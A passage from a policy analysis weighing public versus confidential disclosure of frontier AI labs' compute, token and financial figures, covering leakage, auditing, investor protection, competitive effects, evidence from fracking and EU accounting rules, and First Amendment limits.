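All six proposals favour publishing at least most figures, whereas the EU's law and the 2023 US order kept compute figures within government. Who should see the figures depends on what they are for. Investors can't compare labs using figures that only a regulator has seen, but a regulator can check whether a model has crossed a threshold without disclosing the exact number.

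Publishing industry totals, as Chan and colleagues suggest, is a compromise, but it may not protect each lab's figures well because there are so few frontier labs. Suppose a regulator announces that three labs spent $30 billion on research compute. If Harbor has published its own $8 billion and another lab its $12 billion, anyone can work out that the third spent $10 billion. Even if no lab publishes anything, each one can subtract its own spending from the total to learn what its two rivals spent together.

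Secrecy about methods also has limits. The AI 2040 plan includes a very rough estimate that 67% of advances in methods would leak under open research. If inspectors released only edited reports, 47% would still leak, largely because researchers could remember what they had learned. Isolating researchers inside the data centres would reduce the figure to 14%.

### Delay and precision

A delay matters much more to some users than to others. An economist estimating the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers can use figures that are several years old, but a daily warning system would be useless if its figures were a month old. The delay for company accounts falls between the two. Anthropic published its third-quarter results 33 days after the quarter ended.

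Even a short delay makes a fast-growing lab's figures well out of date. If Harbor's compute grows fourfold a year, a figure published a year late is only a quarter of its current compute. Forecasters could still calculate past growth exactly from a series of such figures. Competitors could do the same and extend that growth to estimate Harbor's current compute, so the delay mainly hides sudden changes of plan from them.

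Labs could also publish ranges, but these can be too wide. In the EU's template for public summaries of training data, the top category for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens. Several frontier models could fall into that category despite large differences in how much text they were trained on.

Publishing even a fairly narrow range for training compute would improve on outside estimates. For Harbor, the highest outside estimate is between 4.7 and 21 times the lowest, depending on what analysts know about its spending. A published range in which the top was twice the bottom would be much more precise. Rounding to one significant figure would usually be more precise still. Harbor's 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would become 4 × 10²⁶, an error of 11%. Wan and colleagues already accept one significant figure when companies report how many outsiders have special access to a model.

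### Audits and common definitions

An ordinary audit checks a company's financial statements, which don't include FLOP or tokens. Under the oil and gas rules that Strauss and O'Reilly admire, the production figures in companies' accounts are also usually labeled unaudited. Companies can still face penalties for misleading investors, which gives them a reason to be careful.

Auditors could do more for labs, since data centres already keep detailed electronic records. An auditor could test the metering system and then inspect a random sample of days, because checking every daily total by hand would be impractical. The outside auditors in the White House accord could do this work if companies widened their task beyond safety controls. The hardest part would still be classifying the computing. For example, when a lab's agents write code for both a new model and a customer product, the auditor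 needs a rule for dividing the cost.

Compute totals depend on how operations are counted. *Please Report Your Compute* notes that some researchers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, although together they are about two FLOP. Two labs with identical training runs could therefore honestly report totals that differ by a factor of two.

Tokens have the same problem. Suppose one lab charges $4.00 per million tokens and another charges $3.50, but the second lab's system splits the same text into 25% more tokens. The second lab then charges about $4.38 for text that costs $4.00 at the first. A standard set of texts could provide a conversion rate between the two labs' tokens, much as oil and gas producers convert gas into barrels of oil by its energy content. That conversion lets investors add up production, though the two fuels still differ in value. Output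 from weak and strong models would also still differ in value if it were measured in a common token.

### Which gaps would the proposals close?

| Missing information | Closest existing duty | Proposals that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train each model | EU AI Act, for regulators only | *Please Report Your Compute*; AI 2040 plan |
| Division of compute between research and customers | None | IFP; AI 2040 plan; daily totals, if detailed enough |
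| Tokens processed, with revenue and cost per token | None | Strauss and O'Reilly |
| Payments between labs and cloud partners | Filing of important contracts, which covers part of this | Strauss and O'Reilly |
| Accounts of private labs | None for most | dornamoini |
| Compute used by Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group | None | IFP; daily totals; AI 2040 plan |
| Price paid per chip-hour | None | None |
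| Revenue earned by each model | None | None |

The proposal for private companies would require OpenAI to publish accounts much like Anthropic's, but OpenAI may do so anyway if it lists its shares in 2027. The rule would matter more for labs that never plan to list. It would make no difference to Google DeepMind or Meta's AI group, whose parent companies already file accounts.

IFP's list would help forecasters most, because it includes how labs divide their compute between research and serving customers, which neither financial accounts nor satellite images show. The AI 2040 plan would provide the same information more reliably, because labs would do the two kinds of work in different buildings, but it would first require an international agreement that does not exist.

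None of the six would show whether individual models earn back their cost. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend would give a regulator the cost of developing each model. Strauss and O'Reilly's figures would give revenue and serving costs per token, but only for a whole company.

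## What are the arguments for and against making the figures public?

Most of the proposals would make labs' figures public, but confidential reporting to a regulator or a few auditors could achieve some of the same aims. Advocates of publication therefore have to explain why confidential reporting would not be enough. The objections also depend on which figures are published, because a lab's total revenue reveals much less than the compute used for each experiment.

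### Savers, lenders and customers

One argument for disclosure is that people can lose money on a lab they have never invested in directly. Many pension funds own Microsoft shares, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog of signed contracts at the end of 2025. *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) argues that companies drawing on the public's savings on a large scale should meet the same disclosure standards as listed companies.

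They blame the gap partly on the 2012 law that raised the shareholder limits. They would count each investor in a pooled investment vehicle separately, instead of counting the whole vehicle as a single shareholder. They would also count more employees who own shares, and limit how much a company can raise privately before it has to report.

One argument against disclosure is that large private companies are normal. dornamoini gives Cargill, Koch Industries and Mars as examples and agrees that size alone shouldn't force a company to open its books, but thinks frontier labs are different because so many other businesses depend on them. More than a million organisations use OpenAI's technology, and an outage of about 12 hours on 10 June 2025 broke customer-service tools that companies had built on its models.

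Customers could learn from a supplier's published accounts that it was running out of money or would have to raise its prices, but they could not have used the accounts to predict that outage. Their dependence on the supplier is therefore a reason for disclosure, but a weaker one than the outage example suggests.

Confidential reporting works well for professional investors, who can ask for figures before they invest. OpenAI gave its investors such figures in 2024. A financial regulator could also check privately whether banks had lent too much to one lab and its suppliers. Neither arrangement helps someone deciding whether to buy Microsoft shares or a data-centre company's bonds. That is a good reason to publish accounts and compute commitments, but not the FLOP used for each model.

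Investors may still draw the wrong conclusions from published accounts. Anthropic's filing cites more than $40 trillion a year of economic value from knowledge workers, but Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, warns that this is not the same as the revenue available to AI companies. The venture investor Jonathan Tower, quoted in *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026), similarly thinks AI could be hugely important and still cause enormous losses for investors.

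### Early warning

Another argument for disclosure is that governments and the public need time to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* says a growing number of experts, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, want more transparency for this reason. Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who work on AI policy, argue that careful regulation is impossible if the public and even many experts have no idea what labs are building. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded a policy institute, wants labs to disclose new capabilities sooner after noticing them.

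According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how their models did on internal tests, while policymakers often don't. Publishing a lab's accounts would not give policymakers any of this information.

Spending figures could still show that a lab had suddenly moved most of its chips from serving customers to research, which would be a reason to ask what it had found. But quarterly accounts would show the move weeks late, and only if they reported the two uses separately. Anthropic's statement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerating research was a clearer warning than any number in its accounts.

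Governments could get this kind of warning through confidential reports, and labs would probably share more detail if rivals couldn't see it. The argument for publishing the figures is that officials may lack the staff to understand them, be too close to the companies, or keep quiet because they see the new capability as a national advantage. A compromise is to publish the conclusion without the evidence, as METR did after its eleven weeks inside Anthropic. A hospital or power company preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks needs the conclusion much more than a count of chip-hours.

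### Would outsiders catch more mistakes?

Anthropic left its third-quarter revenue out of its October filing, but disclosed that revenue had reached 86 times its level in the last quarter of 2024. Jeremy Kahn, *Fortune*'s AI editor, noticed this, and Forlini multiplied that earlier quarter's $197 million by 86 to get about $16.9 billion. A week later Anthropic published the actual figure, $17.0 billion.

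The episode shows how much careful readers can learn from a public document. It is weaker evidence that publication is better than confidential reporting, since a regulator could have asked for the third-quarter revenue.

Outsiders have a bigger advantage when nobody knows in advance which questions to ask. When METR assessed risks at several labs earlier in 2026, its staff had to write their questions beforehand and tie each one to a specific risk. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss the full answers, and the companies could redact them before publication. Once METR's staff could talk to more people, considerations came up that the small group had missed. Similarly, outsiders could check DeepSeek's training cost only because the company had published technical details of the model.

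Access for vetted researchers could provide some of this benefit without full publication. In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019) studied the effects of public accounts using innovation data that firms had reported confidentially to statistical offices and research centres. With similar access to labs' data, economists could estimate how easily labs substitute compute for researchers, for example, and publish the result without revealing any one lab's budget. However, other researchers could check the estimate only if they got access too.

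### Choosing the flattering number

Labs that disclose voluntarily tend to disclose good news. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong results to publish them for marketing and recruitment, while others leave out weak results or report selectively. They also expect leading labs to advertise gains in compute efficiency, and labs that are behind to be more reluctant to do so.

Readers could treat a lab's silence about its figures as bad news. If everyone did, each lab with better-than-expected figures would have a reason to publish them, until only the labs with the worst figures stayed silent. But a lab can always say it is protecting trade secrets, and readers can't tell whether that is true.

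Anthropic reported an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but by the standard measure it made an operating loss of $567 million. Securities rules required it to publish the loss as well. OpenAI, which is still private, can announce a run rate or a power capacity without disclosing its losses.

Confidential reporting would give a regulator accurate figures for every lab, but the public would still see only the flattering ones. A lighter rule could address this by letting labs choose whether to publish figures, but requiring any they do publish to follow a common definition. Similarly, American rules require a listed company that reports an adjusted profit to show how it differs from the standard figure.

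Common rules help only if they are well written. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that the disclosures required by training data laws often don't serve the laws' stated aims, and that officials often have no good way to check them. A law requiring labs to publish "the cost of training" could have both problems, because it wouldn't specify whether experiments count and an auditor would have no definition to check the figure against.

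### What rivals and foreign governments could learn

Labs' main objection is that detailed figures would reveal their strategy. Chan and colleagues take this concern more seriously for some figures than for others. In their view, how a lab divides its compute between uses reveals its resources and how productive its research is, whereas the capital share of research spending shows how a lab spends its money but not its techniques. They consider improvements in compute efficiency even less sensitive, especially when reported as an industry-wide average.

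| Figure | What a rival could learn | What a foreign government could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and total compute expense | Whether the lab can afford a price war or outbid others for chips | The rough scale of a frontier lab |
| Cost of serving customers | How far the lab could cut prices | Little |
| Research compute | How much the lab is investing in its next models | How large a research programme it would need |
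| Compute for each model | How efficient the lab's methods are | Roughly how many chips a given capability takes |
| Compute for each type of experiment | Which ideas are working and which the lab has dropped | Where to concentrate scarce chips |

Spending on experiments is the most revealing figure because rivals can use it to avoid expensive failures. Suppose Harbor, the invented lab, spends $1 billion on each of five research directions, and only one works. A rival that sees Harbor drop four directions and triple its spending on the fifth can go straight to the fifth and save up to $4 billion.

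If Harbor expects this to happen, it may never start the $5 billion search. Suppose the discovery would earn Harbor $8 billion if it kept the method to itself, but only $4 billion if rivals copied it quickly. The search would make a $3 billion profit in the first case and a $1 billion loss in the second. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* (2025) summarises a theoretical paper about this trade-off, in which disclosure rules affect both how much firms gain from each other's knowledge and their incentive to innovate.

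Labs can reply that rivals learn a lot anyway, from suppliers, leaks and staff who change jobs. Supporters of disclosure can add that copying has some benefit, since the rival's saving in the example frees $4 billion for other research. Publishing the figures a year or two late would also protect most of Harbor's $8 billion, but would make them useless for early warning.

Foreign governments would care most about the compute behind each model. A government that cannot freely buy advanced chips, such as China's, would want to know how many it needs before it starts training one. A reader commenting on the Transformer article worried more generally that openness would leak sensitive information to hostile states. The AI 2040 plan concedes that its open research would help secret projects, but describes badly designed regulation as the greater danger.

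Exact figures may not add much to what such a government already knows. Outside estimates can be several times too high or too low, but they are often accurate enough for deciding whether to build a large data centre. Chinese labs also know from their own work what training takes. A precise figure would mainly help a government avoid buying too few chips or too many. A figure from a lab with unusually efficient methods could matter more, because it would show that a small number of chips was enough.

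Confidential reporting reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because an office holding compute figures for every frontier model would be an attractive target for spies.

### Evidence from fracking and European accounts

Researchers have tested whether forced disclosure reduces innovation in other industries. One of the clearest cases is fracking, in which companies pump fluid into rock to release gas. Since 2010, 18 US states have required companies to publish the chemicals they use. NBER's *Fracking Disclosures by Firms Spur Productivity, Slow Innovation* (2019) summarises a study of Pennsylvania by Fetter, Steck, Timmins and Wrenn, which used data on the chemicals and gas production of individual wells.

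After the rules took effect, companies' mixtures became more alike, and they were most likely to copy the most productive companies. Companies that adopted the leaders' mixtures got more from their wells than similar companies that didn't. But the most productive quarter of companies experimented less, and the share of their wells that used experimental mixtures fell from 15% before the rules to 5.7% afterwards.

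The fall is large, though some of it may have happened anyway as a young industry settled on recipes that worked. The more important limit is that the companies had to publish lists of chemicals. These are recipes, so they resemble a lab's training methods, data mixture or detailed breakdown of experiments rather than its total revenue or compute expense. Oil and gas companies also publish their production and average costs, under the rules that Strauss and O'Reilly want to adapt, but the study doesn't test the effect of those figures.

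The study by Breuer and colleagues is closer to the case of company accounts. Limited-liability companies in the European Union have to publish financial statements, but each country can let smaller private firms publish much less, and the size limits differ between countries. To measure how strict the rules were for each industry in each country, Breuer and colleagues applied every country's limits to the same Europe-wide mix of firm sizes in that industry. They used one standard mix so that a country's own firms growing past the limits couldn't distort its results. They then compared strictness with innovation in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018.

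Forcing another 10% of an industry's firms to report was associated with a 5% fall in the share of firms that innovated (from 40% to 38%, for example). The average firm spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall, because a few mostly larger firms spent more. Firms that had to report innovated less, while others seemed to benefit from reading the reports.

Germany offered a second test because it barely enforced its reporting rules until 2007. Breuer and colleagues followed more than 20,000 German firms from 2002 to 2013. The new enforcement covered limited-liability firms, so they compared local markets that had many of these firms with markets that had few. Fewer firms innovated where enforcement had more effect, and this time total local spending on innovation fell too. The decline seemed to come mainly from small markets with only one or two firms. Larger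 competitors had probably learned from the published accounts which niches were profitable.

These results matter for labs because the firms published only ordinary accounts, not technical secrets. Competitors can learn from a figure like Anthropic's 85% margin where profits are high. But the largest European companies had to report throughout, so the study compares smaller firms and can't show what disclosure does to a company worth a trillion dollars. "Innovation" in the study also includes adopting a product or method that other firms already have. Reporting also made it easier for firms to raise money, but for most of them this benefit was smaller than their losses.

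People who think AI is advancing too fast could see a fall in innovation as an advantage. If rivals could copy every new method within weeks, labs would have less reason to rush to find one. The AI 2040 plan relies partly on this effect. Under its rules, a lab could avoid a risky line of research because it would see if a competitor started on it. Only the research records would provide that reassurance, not a spending total. In the short run, open methods would also help slower labs catch up, putting more companies at the frontier.

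### What happened after Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's S-1 gave rivals their first official look at a leading American lab's accounts. If totals and margins are dangerous to publish, we would expect competitors to have used Anthropic's.

OpenAI did compete hard on price, but it had started before the filing. Parekh discussed its discounts in a post published on 26 October, before the S-1 appeared that day. He cited a report by The Information that the discounts had drawn business away from Anthropic, including that of the software companies Replit and Rippling. Anthropic had also been cutting prices and offering promotions. OpenAI could already have known that Anthropic's margins left room to undercut it, since reporters had put one measure of them at 80% in September.

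Palazzolo found that reporters had already published many details in the filing. There is no good evidence yet that the filing changed a rival's prices or plans, but this is only weak support for disclosure. Six weeks is too short to see a change in research strategy, and if OpenAI cuts prices later, it might just be continuing what it was doing before.

The filing made competition less even. OpenAI can now read Anthropic's revenue, compute expense and margins every quarter. Analysts who want OpenAI's figures for comparison have to rely on leaks and executives' remarks, according to Forlini. A rule that applied to every lab in the country at once would remove this disadvantage, but it would leave them all more exposed to companies outside the rule, such as labs in other countries.

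The filing's text may have revealed more about Anthropic's strategy than its figures did. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't succeed in using AI to build better AI, and indicated that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

### Alarm or reassurance?

Some people worry that a lab will raise its spending if it sees a rival's jump. But a lab that has overestimated a rival's spending may feel less pressure to spend when it sees the real figure.

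Suppose Harbor wants to match a rival's spending on research compute but knows only that it is between $6 billion and $18 billion. The table shows how Harbor's budget would change if it learned the actual figure.

| Harbor's budget without disclosure | Rival really spends $10 billion | Rival really spends $16 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $18 billion, to be safe | Falls by $8 billion | Falls by $2 billion |
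| $12 billion, the middle of the range | Falls by $2 billion | Rises by $4 billion |

If labs plan for the worst case about their rivals, disclosure reduces spending whatever the true figure is. If they plan around their best guess, disclosure can raise or lower spending, and the average effect is small unless their guesses are usually too low or too high. Outside estimates are imprecise, with the top of the range for Google DeepMind's computing capacity two and a half times the bottom.

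Labs' current announcements probably encourage racing more than a full set of figures would. A lab that wants to impress investors announces its largest commitments, which may be spread over decades and partly conditional, so audited spending would often look smaller. But frequent figures would show every sudden increase. The proposal for daily compute totals relies on rivals watching one another closely and raising the alarm about a surge, but a rival that sees one may speed up instead.

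The argument that disclosure could fuel a race mostly concerns research compute and signs of rapid progress. Revenue figures can also intensify a race by showing investors that the leader's approach makes money, but a lab would find it harder to respond to a rival's sales within weeks. Reporting confidentially to a regulator would avoid alarming anyone, but it would also leave exaggerated fears in place unless the regulator could tell labs that no rival had pulled far ahead.

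There is little direct evidence for either effect. OpenAI published its perplexity figures in November 2026, and Anthropic responded with figures of its own twelve days later, but neither company's later spending is known yet.

### Partial and managed figures

Some opponents think publishing a partial figure can do more harm than publishing none. The usual example is DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost, which many people compared with other companies' entire budgets. Figures that accounting rules require can also mislead. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 led to alarming headlines, although most of it was a paper loss.

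Lorica could explain the loss to readers the next day because the filing also showed its cause. Someone who sees only a leaked net loss may not be able to find out why it happened.

The objection that figures can mislead is strongest for any figure that people treat as complete, such as the cost of a final training run, a net loss or a total of future commitments. It is much weaker for an itemised report. Secrecy wouldn't prevent misleading figures either, because people would use estimates instead. For example, the early count of Anthropic's commitments from public documents was far too low.

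Judging a lab by a figure also gives the lab a reason to improve the figure without improving what it is meant to measure. Harbor spends $8 billion on research compute, $4 billion on inference and $1 billion on researchers. If officials took a high capital share (compute's share of research spending) as a sign that AI was replacing researchers, Harbor could lower its share from 89% to 86% by relabeling $2 billion of research compute as inference. Research would then drop from two thirds of its compute expense to half, though the total would still be $12 billion.

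Totals are harder to manipulate than breakdowns and ratios because they can be checked against a supplier's bill. An auditor who can see what each chip was doing could also catch false labels for how the chips were used. It is harder to deal with a lab that changes its behaviour to improve its figures, because the figures would be accurate and an audit would find nothing wrong. For example, a lab might delay a large experiment until after the quarter ends, or train a model in a worse way to keep its reported compute below a legal limit.

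Confidential reporting removes some of the temptation to distort figures, depending on who receives them. Breuer and colleagues trusted their innovation data partly because firms had reported it confidentially and so had little reason to distort it for competitors or investors. But a lab reporting to a regulator that can restrict its models would still have a strong reason to make its figures look harmless.

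### Small firms and free speech

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues against many of the disclosure rules governments have proposed. It invests in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in lighter rules. In the firm's article *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that large companies can spread the cost of compliance across big legal teams, while a start-up may not even have a lawyer on staff. Mistakes can bring penalties, in some cases criminal ones, so even a small firm has to check everything carefully. Different rules in each US state would add to the work. If start-ups fall behind as a result, the market becomes more concentrated.

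The European evidence partly supports this, since mandatory reporting shifted innovation towards larger firms. But a law can exempt small companies. Few start-ups will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California's stricter duties apply only to developers that also have revenue above $500 million. MiniMax published detailed research costs when its nine-month revenue was only about $53 million, but it was preparing to list its shares, and a company doing that is already paying lawyers and auditors.

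The burden of disclosure also depends on the figure. A lab can add up its cloud bills fairly easily, but to sort every chip-hour by type of experiment, it would need a new recording system and would have to agree on the categories with its auditors.

Perault's legal objection could apply to companies of any size. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people and companies from being forced to speak. Courts generally allow the government to require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. Other disclosure requirements have to pass a stricter test.

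Perault relies on two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court struck down a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful material, because it required companies to give an opinion on a subjective question. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law requiring social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderated content. The court found that the reports would make companies express views on controversial subjects, which goes beyond stating the terms of a transaction.

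Revenue, chip-hours and FLOP are facts, so requiring labs to disclose them looks much safer legally than the requirements in those cases. Financial accounts are the safest, since listed American companies have published them since the 1930s. Compute figures are less certain, because a lab could argue that the FLOP used to train a model is not a term of any sale, and that the number has become controversial because laws treat it as a sign of danger. The requirements most open to legal challenge would be those that call for judgement about, for example, how much of a lab's progress came from AI doing the research, or what risks its next model might pose.

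Perault directs most of his criticism at predictions and safety assessments, and he accepts that some factual disclosures could be lawful and useful. He suggests a short fact sheet for each model, with items such as its release date, supported languages and scores on standard tests, but nothing about compute, cost or revenue.

Making the reports confidential would not settle the First Amendment question. According to Perault, the court in *NetChoice v. Bonta* held that the amendment also limits what the government can require companies to tell it in private. This objection does not apply to the EU's rules on training compute.
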